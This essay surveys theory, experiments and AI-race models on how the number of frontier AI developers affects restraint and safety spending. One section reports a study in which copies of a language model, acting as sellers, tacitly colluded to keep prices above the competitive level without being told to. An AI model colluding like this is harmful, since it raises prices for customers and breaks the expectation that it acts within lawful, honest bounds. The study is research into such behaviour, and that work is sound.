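Large companies can fall behind the frontier and then return. Meta and Google both did so in 2025 and 2026, because their other businesses paid for the next attempt. A start-up that misses one generation of models may not be able to afford the next. If this pattern holds, the remaining developers will increasingly be those with a rich parent company or very large revenue of their own.

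## What theory and experiments say about group size and cooperation

There were between three and about a dozen frontier developers in late 2026, depending on the rule used to count them. Since the 1960s, economists and political scientists have studied how a difference of that size affects cooperation, though mostly in other groups, such as trade unions, cartels and countries that share an atmosphere.

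### Who pays for a shared good

The best-known argument that large groups cooperate badly comes from Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*. It concerns collective goods, which everyone in a group enjoys once anyone has provided them. A lower chance of a disaster that would strike every developer is one example. A member who pays for such a good bears the whole cost and gets only a share of the benefit. Olson showed that a member will pay for it alone only if

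F > C / V

where F is the member's share of the group's benefit, C is the cost of the good and V is its value to the whole group.

Suppose a safety measure costs 20 and is worth 100 to the group. With four equal members, each gets 25 and would pay the whole 20 rather than go without. With six, each gets about 17 and nobody will pay alone. But if one member of a group of ten gets 40% of the benefit, that member still pays and the other nine contribute nothing. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small. A field of twelve that one firm dominates may therefore provide more safety than a field of six equals, so the effective number of firms can matter more than the simple count.

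Olson gave three reasons why larger groups do worse. Each member gets a smaller share of the benefit, so the amount members provide falls further below what is best for the group. Any one member or small subgroup is also less likely to gain enough to provide the good on its own. Finally, organising is harder when there are more people to find and bargain with.

Olson firmly predicted failure only for what he called latent groups, such as the stockholders of a large corporation, in which nobody notices whether any one member contributes. These groups get nothing unless a penalty or a private reward persuades members to contribute. In an intermediate group, no member would contribute alone, but each can tell whether the others are contributing, and he thought such a group might or might not succeed. A dozen developers that follow one another's releases closely are at most an intermediate group.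 Olson's evidence on small groups was also thin. In one large bank, the subgroups that took action averaged 6.5 members and the others averaged 14, but the bank's secretary explained that the bank kept committees small when it wanted action.

Olson also distinguished collective goods by whether newcomers leave less for existing members. A lower tax is an inclusive good because one firm's gain takes nothing from the others, so firms lobbying for it welcome new members. When firms hold back output to keep a price high, the high price is an exclusive good, since an outsider's extra sales come out of theirs. Keeping the price high usually requires every firm to take part, so any firm can demand a lot in return for joining. Olson allowed an exception for outsiders whose costs rise steeply as they expand, because they can't take the whole market.

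Restraint among AI developers involves both kinds of good. Lowering one developer's risk of disaster doesn't raise the risk for others, but customers who leave a cautious developer go to a rival. An outsider that lacked enough chips would fit Olson's exception.

Chamberlin (1974), in *Provision of Collective Goods As a Function of Group Size*, showed that this distinction changes Olson's result. Olson had concluded that larger groups provide less of a good, both in total and relative to the optimal amount. Chamberlin found that the total falls with group size for exclusive goods but rises for inclusive ones. When others contribute to an inclusive good, each member is in effect richer, so it cuts its own contribution by less than the others have added.

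Suppose each member of a group has 100 units and wants the total spent on the shared good to equal what it keeps for itself. Two members then contribute 33 each, or 67 in total. Four contribute 20 each, or 80 in total, and ten contribute 9 each, or 91 in total. If members value the two kinds of spending equally, the group would do best if everyone contributed 50, which would bring the totals to 100, 200 and 500. Larger groups therefore contribute more in total but fall much further short of the best total for the group.

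The effect of group size also depends on how steeply the cost of contributing rises. Esteban and Ray's *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox* models groups that lobby against one another for a prize. If the cost of effort rises at least as steeply as the square of the effort, larger groups are more effective even when the members have to divide the prize, because each member can contribute a small effort at little cost. Safety research may work this way, since developers can split it up and share the results. Delay does not, because ten developers each waiting a week does not produce a ten-week delay.

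### Why retaliation gets harder

In Olson's basic model, each member decides without expecting the others to react. But countries and companies deal with each other repeatedly and can answer one breach with another. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, gave three reasons why such retaliation works less well among many countries than between two.

Cooperation is harder in larger groups partly because bargaining and staying informed take more effort. In the Cuban missile crisis, two governments found a common interest under great pressure. Many governments had to find one in 1914, and it was far harder to work out who mattered and what each wanted.

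Oye also pointed out that a larger group is more likely to include a country that cares little about the future, can't tell cooperation from cheating, or is too weak at home to carry out a consistent policy. The earlier example of nine rivals, each 90% likely to hold back, shows the same problem, but in Oye's version no one has to be reckless. A cautious developer could also start a race by misreading a rival's training run.

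Oye's third reason is that punishment is harder to target in larger groups. When two prisoners face each other repeatedly, one can punish a betrayal by betraying the other next time, and only the culprit suffers. Among twenty prisoners, if any one confession convicts them all, retaliating this way also hurts the eighteen who kept quiet, and they may retaliate in turn. Similarly, a developer that responds to a rival's breach by speeding up its own work raises the danger for every developer that was still holding back.

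Oye described two remedies. Countries can agree on rules and enforce them together, which allows them to punish only the violator. For example, the Western allies and Japan had a committee, CoCom, that listed the goods no member should sell to the Soviet Union, so nobody had to retaliate over sales of anything else. Countries can also cooperate in smaller groups, for instance by opening trade with one partner at a time. The gains are smaller, though, and the countries left out may retaliate. Oye warned that small groups do not work for an embargo, because a single supplier outside the group can sell the target what it needs. Restraint on AI resembles an embargo if any one developer could cause a disaster, and a trade deal if each developer's caution reduces the danger.

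### The patience that restraint requires

In the theory of repeated games, a larger group needs more patience to cooperate. Suppose N equal firms share a market worth 1 per period and all keep their prices high, so each earns 1/N. A firm that slightly undercuts the others takes the whole market for one period, but the others then cut their prices and nobody earns anything after that.

The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the value a firm puts today on a profit of 1 in the next period. Keeping the price high is worth 1/N + δ/N + δ²/N + …, which adds up to (1/N) / (1 − δ). Cheating is worth 1. Restraint therefore holds if

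δ ≥ 1 − 1/N

To sustain restraint, two firms need a discount factor of at least 0.5, four need 0.75 and twelve need 0.92. The threshold rises because a firm that cheats takes the whole market however many rivals it has, while its reward for restraint shrinks as more firms split the market.

The length of a period stands for the detection lag, the time between a breach and the moment the others learn of it and respond. Let T be that lag in years, and let r be the yearly rate at which the future loses value for a firm, which combines ordinary impatience with the chance that the race ends. A cheat now has the whole market for T years. Cheating doesn't pay if 1/N is at least 1 − e^(−rT), which means

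T ≤ −ln(1 − 1/N) / r

At r = 0.5, a profit a year from now is worth about 61% of the same profit today. That discount rate would be very high for an ordinary business, but it is reasonable for a developer that thinks the race may well be over within two or three years.

The condition is milder if firms compete by choosing how much to produce. A firm that cheats by producing more also lowers the price it gets, and after cooperation breaks down, the firms still earn the modest profits of normal competition. With a straight-line demand curve and constant costs, the required discount factor is (N + 1)² / (N² + 6N + 1). The table gives both versions, with the longest lag at which restraint can hold when r = 0.5.

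| Firms | Discount factor, price competition | Longest lag | Discount factor, quantity competition | Longest lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 17 months | 0.53 | 15 months |
| 3 | 0.67 | 10 months | 0.57 | 13 months |
| 4 | 0.75 | 7 months | 0.61 | 12 months |
| 6 | 0.83 | 4 months | 0.67 | 10 months |
| 12 | 0.92 | 2 months | 0.78 | 6 months |

Restraint gets gradually harder to sustain as the number of firms grows, but there is no number at which it suddenly becomes impossible. Faster detection can make up for a larger number of firms. Under price competition, twelve firms that respond to a breach within two months can sustain restraint about as well as two firms that take 17 months. At an annual discount rate of 0.5, restraint can survive among at most four firms if they take six months to respond, eight if they take three months and 24 if they take one month.

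A breach may also go unnoticed. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) derives the condition for two sellers to keep cooperating when a rival notices a breach with probability ρ. Extended to N firms competing on price, the condition becomes δ ≥ (N − 1) / (N − 1 + ρ). With a 50% chance of noticing a breach, two firms need as much patience as three that always notice, and four need as much as seven that always notice. A developer that hides its work well can therefore weaken restraint as much as several new rivals would.

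These formulas fit a technology race only loosely. They assume that rivals can take back what a cheat has gained, but a developer that breaks an agreement might win a lead that nobody can close, so the threat of later competition would not deter it. They also assume that the others will carry out a punishment that costs them money too, when they might prefer to resume cooperating. On the other hand, the formulas leave out the extra danger that a developer exposes itself to by breaking away. If that danger is great enough, the situation is an assurance game, where restraint does not depend on a threat of punishment.

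### How many must join

Restraint may not require every developer to take part. In a 1973 article on hockey helmets and similar choices, the economist Thomas Schelling considered many people who each face the same two options. Each prefers one option whatever the others do, but everyone is better off the more people choose the other one. Schelling's k, the size of the minimum coalition, is the smallest number of people who gain by jointly giving up their preferred option even if nobody else does.

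Suppose holding back lowers a developer's payoff by 1 but raises every developer's payoff, including its own, by 0.3. If three developers hold back, each gains 0.9 and loses 1, so they are worse off than if none of them had. If four do, each gains 1.2 and comes out ahead. The smallest coalition that benefits its members is therefore four, whether there are four developers or forty. A larger N makes such a coalition easier to find, since it requires only a third of the developers in a field of twelve but all of them in a field of four.

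This is true only if outsiders do not hurt the members. Suppose that each developer that holds back also loses 0.1 in business to every outsider. The minimum coalition is still four when there are four developers, but it rises to five when there are six and to six when there are twelve. The minimum grows with the number of developers, but more slowly. Which of today's developers a coalition would need depends on costs and risks that vary by firm.

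A coalition that benefits all its members may still fall apart, because each would be better off leaving while the others kept cooperating. The economist Scott Barrett analysed this problem in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). A treaty is self-enforcing if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

In the simplest version, every unit of effort to reduce pollution gives each country a benefit of 1, and making q units costs a country q²/2. A country acting alone makes one unit. Members of a treaty take one another's benefits into account, so in a treaty of three each makes three units. If one leaves, it drops to one unit and the remaining two drop to two each. Total effort falls by four, so the country that left loses 4 in benefits and saves 4 in costs. It gains nothing by leaving, so a treaty of three barely holds. In a treaty of four, a country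 that leaves loses 6 and saves 7.5, so the treaty collapses.

In one version of Barrett's model, the largest treaty that holds has three members, whether ten countries share the problem or a hundred. With ten, that treaty achieves only about 12% of the gains from full cooperation. Larger treaties can hold in other versions, but mainly when cooperation gains little. In both Schelling's model and Barrett's, the number of parties that must join or stay matters more than the total number. Only Barrett's result is discouraging, and it assumes that nobody can impose penalties and that members respond to a departure only by adjusting their own effort.

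Reinhard Selten, a game theorist, found a similar limit for cartels in 1973. His article's title, *A Simple Model of Imperfect Competition, where 4 Are Few and 6 Are Many*, gives the result. Firms first decide whether to join a cartel that sets binding production quotas, and then they produce. The reason for the limit is easy to see if the cartel fixes its output first and an outsider then chooses its own. Let a monopoly's profit be 100. A cartel of all N firms gives each member 100/N, while a firm that stays out alone earns 25 whatever N is. With three firms each member gets 33, and with four each gets 25, so they join. With five, each would get 20, so a firm would earn more by staying out. Selten's firms cannot cheat once they have joined, so the limit comes entirely from the incentive to stay out while others restrict their output.

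### Oligopolies in the laboratory

Many experiments have tested how the number of competitors affects cooperation by having people run imaginary firms for real money. In most of them, participants repeatedly choose how much to produce against the same rivals, and the price falls as total output rises. Participants collude when they hold output below the Nash equilibrium.

Huck, Normann and Oechssler reviewed earlier experiments and ran new ones with two, three, four and five firms under the same rules (*Two are Few and Four are Many*, 2001; journal version 2004). Two firms colluded to some extent. Three usually produced about the equilibrium amount. Groups of four or five never colluded, and typically produced the equilibrium amount or more.

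More practice does not seem to lead four firms to lasting collusion. Earlier researchers had reported that collusion slowly develops over 1,200 periods of play. When Oechssler, Roomets and Roth let groups play for that long, pairs drifted toward collusion, but no group of four became permanently collusive, and average output in the groups of four always stayed above the equilibrium.

*Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* (Hanaki and Masiliūnas, 2021) reviews the later work. Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr (2018) pooled published experiments and found more collusion with two firms than with three or four. In their own experiments, they also found more collusion with three firms than with four. Experiments in which firms set prices gave similar results.

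Adding a firm in these experiments gives each participant one more person to coordinate with, and it also changes everyone's profits from colluding and from cheating. Hanaki and Masiliūnas separated these two effects in an experiment with 360 participants, who played 20 rounds in fixed groups. Under the usual rules with two firms, the gain from colluding was 0.89 times the extra profit from cheating on the agreement. With four firms, it was only 0.64 times. In another version, each firm's profit depended on the average output of its rivals instead of the total, which kept the ratio at 0.64 with two, three or four firms.

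Under the usual rules, smaller markets were more collusive, as in earlier studies. In the adjusted version, the number of firms had no effect on average output or profit. Hanaki and Masiliūnas concluded that the effect in earlier experiments came from incentives, or from where the collusive choice lay among the options, and not from the number of firms itself. If the same is true outside the laboratory, a new developer makes restraint harder mainly by taking customers from the leaders. The largest groups had only four firms, so the experiment can't show whether a dozen would have trouble coordinating even with unchanged incentives.

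The experiments resemble an AI race only to a limited extent. Participants saw the results after every round and could try again, whereas a developer might not learn of a rival's training run until the model comes out. Nobody could lose more than a few euros or dollars. Several of the experiments that found a number effect also barred participants from talking to each other, while the heads of AI companies talk in public and can negotiate, within the limits of competition law. The experiments help explain what happens when rivals must reach an understanding by watching one another.

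### Large groups that contributed more

Public-goods experiments are closer to the shared-safety part of AI restraint. Each participant divides some tokens between a private account and a group account. A token in the private account pays only its owner, while a token in the group account pays a smaller amount, say 0.3 of a token, to every member of the group. Selfish participants would put everything in their private accounts, although the group would earn more if everyone put everything in the group account.

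R. Mark Isaac and James Walker reported in 1988 that contributions to a public good fell when groups grew from four to ten members, according to Hanaki and Masiliūnas. The drop disappeared when the experimenters kept each member's return on a token the same in both group sizes. Hanaki and Masiliūnas later found the same pattern in oligopolies.

*Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods* (Isaac, Walker and Williams, 1994; first circulated as a working paper in 1991) compared groups of 4 and 10 with much larger groups of 40 and 100. When each contributed token returned 0.3 of its value to every member, the groups of 40 and 100 contributed a larger share of their tokens than the groups of 4 and 10. When it returned 0.75, group size made little difference. These results contradicted the common view that larger groups are worse at providing shared goods.

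One explanation is the size of the minimum coalition, which is four at a return of 0.3, as in the example above. That is everyone in a group of four but only a tenth of a group of 40, where each participant can more easily believe that three others will contribute.

The experiments therefore suggest that adding developers will not necessarily make each one spend less on safety, provided each developer's own benefit from that spending stays the same. But giving away tokens in these experiments does not put a participant at a disadvantage in any later contest. If a developer's caution lets rivals overtake it, the oligopoly experiments are the better guide.

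*A Rationale for Non-Monotonic Group-Size Effect in Repeated Provision of Public Goods* (Wang and Zudenkova, 2014) suggests that cooperation is strongest in medium-sized groups. It models groups that meet repeatedly and whose members are sometimes unable to contribute. In a small group, an extra member makes it more likely that somebody can contribute in any given period, which makes continued cooperation more valuable. In a large group, free riding outweighs this advantage.

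### Cartels in real markets

Cartels show what happens when the stakes are large and the members can talk. Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow survey the research on them in *What Determines Cartel Success?* (2006). Among older studies, George Hay and Daniel Kelley found that nearly four-fifths of the price-fixing conspiracies prosecuted in the United States in the 1960s and early 1970s had ten members or fewer. Arthur Fraas and Douglas Greer looked at about 600 American cases dating back to 1910 and found that the median number of firms was eight and the most common number was four.

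In the laboratory, collusion disappears in groups well below eight. Cartel members can meet, agree on quotas, inspect one another's sales and compensate firms that lose out, and many of the larger cartels had a trade association to do this. Participants in experiments usually can't do any of these things.

Prosecution records are a biased sample, though. Two or three firms may be able to keep prices high without an agreement that a court could punish, so the smallest groups are probably under-represented. Large conspiracies may be over-represented, because each extra member is another who might confess. The records also do not show how many industries of each size never had a cartel.

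Levenstein and Suslow found no simple relationship between the number of firms in an industry and how well its cartels succeeded. Cheating did end some cartels, but the entry of new firms and the need to renegotiate when conditions changed were greater problems. The repeated-game formula treats the number of firms as fixed, so it leaves out the effect of entry. A cartel of eight that has worked out its shares may be stable, while a cartel of four may collapse when a fifth firm arrives and wants a share. If AI developers are similar, restraint would suffer most while their number is growing quickly, and might recover if the number settled, even at a higher level.

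Cartels exist to raise profits at the expense of customers, so courts try to break them up. An agreement to test AI models for longer could instead cost developers money and benefit outsiders, which would give members less reason to keep it and governments more reason to help.

### AI agents that set prices

Keppo and colleagues tested whether group size has the same effect when AI systems make the decisions. They had copies of one language model, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1, set prices for competing sellers. They told each copy to maximise long-run profit and showed it its own sales and profits and all sellers' past prices. The copies weren't told to collude and couldn't message each other. A run ended when all prices had stayed within 5% of one another for 100 rounds in a row, or after 1,000 rounds. The researchers did ten runs for each number of sellers.

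The last column in the table below is recalculated from the study's demand formula. Keppo and colleagues measured every price against $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. If the other settings stayed the same, the competitive price falls to about $1.37 with three sellers, $1.33 with four and $1.31 with five.

| Sellers | Average rounds until prices settled | Average price | Above $1.47 | Above the competitive price for that number |
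|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 195 | $1.80 | 22% | 22% |
| 3 | 208 | $2.00 | 36% | 46% |
| 4 | 542 | $1.63 | 11% | 23% |
| 5 | Not within 1,000 | $1.51 | 3% | 15% |

Excluding the 100 steady rounds used to test for stability, sellers took about 95 rounds to reach a stable high price in groups of two, 108 in groups of three and 442 in groups of four. Groups of five never reached one. The effect on prices was less regular. Three sellers charged more than two, and against the adjusted benchmark four did about as well as two. The price given for five sellers is the lowest that any of them charged in the last round, so the typical price was somewhat higher. Prices with five sellers were unstable but not fully competitive.

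The groups of three may have succeeded partly because the price they found, $2.00, is a round number that each copy might expect the others to choose. By the study's demand formula, it is also almost exactly the price that maximises three sellers' joint profit. Hanaki and Masiliūnas had relabelled the options in their experiment to rule out this kind of coincidence.

Differences between sellers mattered as much as their number. When Keppo and colleagues paired a patient seller with one instructed to care only about the current round, the price fell from 22% above the competitive level to 10% above it. When one of two patient sellers could not see the other's past prices, the price fell to 7% above the competitive level. Both drops are larger than the drop from adding two more patient sellers, at least against the adjusted benchmark. But pairing the model with a smaller one left the price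 almost unchanged, because the smaller model learned to follow the larger one's lead.

These sellers were more alike than AI developers are, since most were copies of a single model with the same instructions. They could also see a price cut one round after it happened, and none could win anything like a decisive lead. The experiment is better evidence about which changes make an understanding harder to reach than about how many developers could reach one. A new developer that cares less about the future than the others, or whose work they can't observe, could weaken restraint more than several that resemble the existing ones.

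## AI race models in which more developers mean more risk

The repeated-game formulas for cartels leave out both a lasting prize for getting ahead and a disaster that strikes everyone. In three models of AI races that include both, from 2013 and 2026, more developers usually mean more danger. The reasons differ between the models, and in two of them an added developer makes no difference or reduces the danger under some conditions.

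### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) models N teams racing to build the first very powerful AI.

- Capability, c, is how good a team is at building AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which reuses the idea, describes it as how quickly a firm could develop the AI, given its talent, money and other resources, if it took no precautions.
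- The weight of capability, μ, is the highest capability a team can have. Each team draws its capability at random between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely.
- Safety, s, runs from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions).
- Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who builds the AI, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's works, and 0 if there is a disaster. When μ is large, differences in skill outweigh anything a team could gain by lowering s, but when μ is small, a reckless team can easily beat a more skilled one.

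Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and his co-authors thought in 2013 that this was close to reality, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. In equilibrium every team chooses the same s and wins with probability 1/N. If one team then cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to it and a rival's victory is worth s(1 − e), so the gain is ε/μ × se. The cost is the extra risk in the cases where it would have won anyway, which is ε/N. The two balance when

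s = μ / (eN)

The probability of disaster is then 1 − μ/(eN). If μ is at least eN, every team takes full precautions and there is no risk.

In this derivation, a new rival makes a team less likely to win, so the team has less to lose by making its own victory dangerous. The rival doesn't change how much the team's chances improve when it skimps on safety. Since the number of teams (N) and the enmity between them (e) appear only as a product, doubling either does the same harm.

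### When teams know how strong their rivals are

If every team knows every team's capability, the most capable team always wins, and its precautions depend on its lead over the runner-up, Δ. If the leader's safety level is s, the runner-up can overtake only by setting its own below s − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of just under s − Δ. Letting the leader win gives it s(1 − e), so it stays behind as long as s is no higher than Δ/e. With e = 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, the leader can set its safety as high as 0.4 and still win. With no lead, that maximum falls to 0.

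The average gap between the top two teams is μ/(N + 1), which is a third of μ with two teams and a sixth with five. More teams therefore mean a smaller lead on average and a more dangerous winner. But a newcomer has this effect only if it is one of the top two. In late 2026, developers could compare their released models on public tests, though they could not see one another's unreleased work, so this case probably fits them better than complete ignorance does. If so, a twelfth developer far behind the leaders would not change the leader's precautions.

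### When extra teams make the race safer

In the remaining case, each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. The same balancing of gains and costs gives a team with capability x a safety level of

s = x / A, where A = e(N − 1) + 1

A team whose capability is A or more takes full precautions. The probability of disaster is 1 − μN / ((N + 1)A) if μ is below A, and (A/μ)^N / (N + 1) otherwise. The table gives this probability for two and five teams with an enmity of 0.5.

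| What each team knows | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 6, two teams | μ = 6, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 8.1% | 19% |

When teams know only their own capability, adding a rival has two opposing effects on risk. Each team takes fewer precautions than a team of the same capability would in a smaller field, because A rises with N. But the most capable team wins, and the best of five teams is usually more capable than the best of two, which lowers the risk.

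At μ = 1, the loss of caution outweighs the gain in capability. The winner's average capability rises from 0.67 to 0.83, but A doubles from 1.5 to 3, so its average safety falls from 0.44 to 0.28 and the risk rises from 56% to 72%.

At μ = 6 many teams are capable enough to take full precautions, and a disaster can happen only if every team's capability is below A. With two teams, A is 1.5, and both fall below it with probability 1/16. With five teams, A is 3, and all five fall below it with probability 1/32. The average risk in these cases is a third with two teams and a sixth with five, so going from two teams to five lowers the overall risk from 2.1% to 0.5%.

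At e = 0.5, the reversal makes five teams safer than two only if μ is above about 3.8. Even at μ = 6, the formula gives the lowest risk with five teams. The risk rises to 3.8% with ten and 15% with twelve, because with twelve a team would need a capability of 6.5 to take full precautions, and none can exceed 6. Armstrong and colleagues advised encouraging teams to merge. They thought splitting teams up would help only in very specific situations, and only if the new teams could somehow forget one another's capabilities.

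They also found that risk is lowest, or tied for lowest, when teams know nobody's capability, including their own. At high enmity, risk is higher when teams know everyone's capability than when they know only their own. These results depend on each team making a single choice that it cannot revise. Fudenberg and Koh point out that such a model cannot address whether rivals can observe and respond to one another. Their paper *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) lets firms change speed at any time, so information about a rival can also help a firm decide to pause.

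### Slicing a fixed pool of resources

In Armstrong's model, teams give up safety directly. Real developers more often give up the staff and computing power that safety work would have used. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of being the first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Safety lowers the chance that AGI proves catastrophic.

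In a model that holds the industry's total resources fixed, splitting them among more firms moves a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. An added firm brings no new chips or researchers, so the whole effect comes from the incentives of firms that face more rivals.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical number of firms above which each firm expects to lose from the arrival of AGI, yet all of them race anyway. Below that number, each firm expects to gain.

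Firms can all prefer that nobody build AGI and still each do better by racing. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the winner gets 100, that every firm loses 200 in a catastrophe, and that the probability of a catastrophe is 10%. Each of N equal firms then expects 0.9 × 100/N − 0.1 × 200, or 90/N − 20. That is 2.5 with four firms and −2 with five, so the critical size, above which every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, lies between four and five. But a fifth firm that stays out while the others race still faces the catastrophe and expects −20, so it does better by racing. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, the danger also grows as firms are added, which would lower the critical size.

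UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where Dziuda and Bueno de Mesquita work, published an account of the paper in which Dziuda said that firms suffer from a catastrophe whether or not they are in the market, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins." The account connects this with AI executives who warn of the risks while investing billions. Such executives may sincerely want rules that bind everyone, because common limits would relieve the commercial pressure to match their rivals.

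The critical size also affects what a government should do. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI nearer. Below the critical size, it can also make AGI safer, since firms spend part of the addition on safety, but above it, the extra resources add to the danger. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, instead of simply taxing or restricting computing power. Applying this advice requires knowing which side of the critical size an industry is on, which in turn requires estimates of the prize and the risk, the two things people disagree about most.

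### What a month of delay must be worth

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, quantifies a race among a few developers during a "takeoff period". This period begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its computing power to spend on building stronger models. Safety research gets 5%, and the rest serves customers.

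In Gan's model, a developer that finishes earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, though not certain to. A year's head start multiplies its odds against a given rival by 2.5. A catastrophe at any developer destroys the value of all of them. Delay usually lowers the total hazard because safety research has longer to accumulate before each more powerful model arrives, but it also adds months in which a catastrophe could happen. Gan calls the net reduction in total hazard from one more month the value of a month. At a value of 1%, a month's delay lowers the expected number of catastrophes over the period by 0.01.

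A developer accepts a month of delay only if the value of a month is at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how strongly a month's head start improves a developer's odds, and π is the prize's share of everything the developers together stand to gain.

This hurdle comes from comparing what one of N developers loses and gains when it slows down by a month. It loses r because its income comes later, and κ(N − 1)π/N because some of its chance of winning passes to its rivals. In return, the industry's hazard falls by only 1/N of the value of a month, because the other N − 1 developers don't slow down. Multiplying the loss and the gain by N gives the hurdle.

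If a common rule slowed every developer together, the hazard would fall by the full value of a month and no developer's odds would change, so the threshold for that value would be r alone. For three developers, Gan sets r at 0.25%, κ at 7.5% and π at one half. With these values, a month must be worth about 8.3% if developers are racing, which is 33 times the threshold under a common rule.

Adding a developer raises both parts of the hurdle, because each one then counts a smaller fraction of the safety its own delay produces and has one more rival to take the prize from. Gan's calibration gives these results.

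| Developers | Hurdle per month | Computing power spent on research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four, racing | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three, under a common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The largest increase is from two developers to three. With four, research reaches 95%, the most the fixed safety share allows, and a fifth developer leaves the risk at 81%. If the model were right, adding developers beyond four would not reduce restraint any further.

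### How much rests on the inputs

The row for three racing developers is an assumption. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose κ so that three developers would use 50% of their computing power for research. Gan calls the numbers an illustrative scenario, not estimates. Only the differences between that row and the others are results, and they depend on the assumed values.

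If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the hurdle for three developers falls to 1.7% a month. A common rule still lowers the probability of catastrophe, but by 21 percentage points instead of 69. If the chance at full speed is below about 12%, no value of κ makes three developers choose 50% speed, because impatience and their neglect of the harm to others would already push them past it. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher gives a probability of 5 to 10%, but those figures are not specific to a full-speed takeoff, for which the risk should be higher. The calibration also fails if the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months.

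In Gan's model, developers earn nothing from serving customers during the takeoff, so the model understates the cost of research. A company that put 95% of its computing power into research would have little or none left for the customers whose payments help cover the cost of its chips. The need for revenue might therefore keep real developers' research share well below the ceiling, in which case a fifth or sixth rival could still matter.

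### One developer's restraint

In Gan's three-developer case, if one developer alone cuts its research to the 0.06% that a common rule would require, the other two reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction that would result if all three made the same cut.

Even that partial response is not certain. According to Gan, rivals slow down in response to a small act of restraint only if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times the value that each developer keeps whether or not it wins, where N is the number of developers. The multiple is 0 with two developers, 3 with three, 8 with four and 120 with twelve. If the prize is smaller, rivals speed up, because a developer with a small chance of winning gains more from extra speed once a competitor has dropped back.

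Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic. In their model, a firm that credibly commits to a slower and safer course leads its competitors to slow down, and all of them can end up better off. The two models differ on whether one developer's voluntary pledge encourages others to slow down or gives them a chance to get ahead. In Gan's model, the effect of a pledge depends on the number of developers and gets worse as that number rises.

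### Audits and the White House Accord

Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six companies signed in September 2026. The accord doesn't limit speed, so each company's hurdle stays where it was and the race continues at the same pace. Audits could still lead companies to do more safety research. If every developer raised its safety share from 5% to 25%, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. The developers would offset part of the benefit by raising their research share from 50% to 75%, the new ceiling. The same safety share under a common rule on speed would reduce the probability to about 4%.

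Gan's estimate of how much audits help depends on how developers race. In Gan's model, developers speed up by taking computing power from customers, while their safety effort stays at a fixed level. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams speed up by cutting safety, so an audit that held every team to full precautions would remove the danger entirely. If real developers gain time mainly by shortening tests, audits could reduce risk much more than Gan's figures suggest. Gan also does not model how well auditors would work, so the figures don't show whether an auditor would find a dangerous flaw.

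### Publishing every finding

In Gan's model, the number of developers stops mattering if every developer publishes its findings on how to make models more capable as soon as it makes them. All developers then work from the same frontier, so none can gain an advantage by moving faster. Each developer's research also raises the danger to all of them in the same proportion as it brings the arrival date forward. The hurdle therefore falls to r for any N, as it does under a common rule.

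Gan calls this open source "in its ideal form" and lists three ways reality falls short. Developers can publish their work months late, which gives them a head start until then. They can keep some research to themselves. Foreign rivals can also read whatever is published, which the model leaves out. Present practice is far from the ideal. Developers that release a model's weights often don't explain everything they did to train it, and the developers that have led the field keep the weights of their best models private.

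In *Racing to the Precipice*, if all teams are equally capable and know it, no team has a lead in capability and the leader's safety level falls to zero, because any team can still get ahead by taking fewer precautions. Publishing research would remove the reason to race only if it also removed every other way of gaining a lead. A developer that shares its methods can still finish earlier by testing for two weeks instead of two months.

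### What a new developer brings

Part of the disagreement among these models comes from what they assume a newcomer adds to the industry.

| Model | What an added developer brings | Effect on the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | A new random draw of capability | Only the winner can cause a disaster |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | No new resources, only a further division of a fixed pool | A larger part of the pool goes into speed |
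| Gan, main version | Computing power equal to that of each existing developer | Total danger stays the same unless developers speed up |
| Gan, alternative version | Computing power equal to that of each existing developer | Each developer is a further source of danger |

Gan's main version oddly assumes that a fourth developer, with its own chips and its own dangerous models, makes the industry no more dangerous at a given speed, because each developer's contribution to the danger shrinks. Gan made this assumption to isolate how the number of developers affects incentives. In the alternative version, each developer contributes as much danger as it would in a field of three, however many developers there are.

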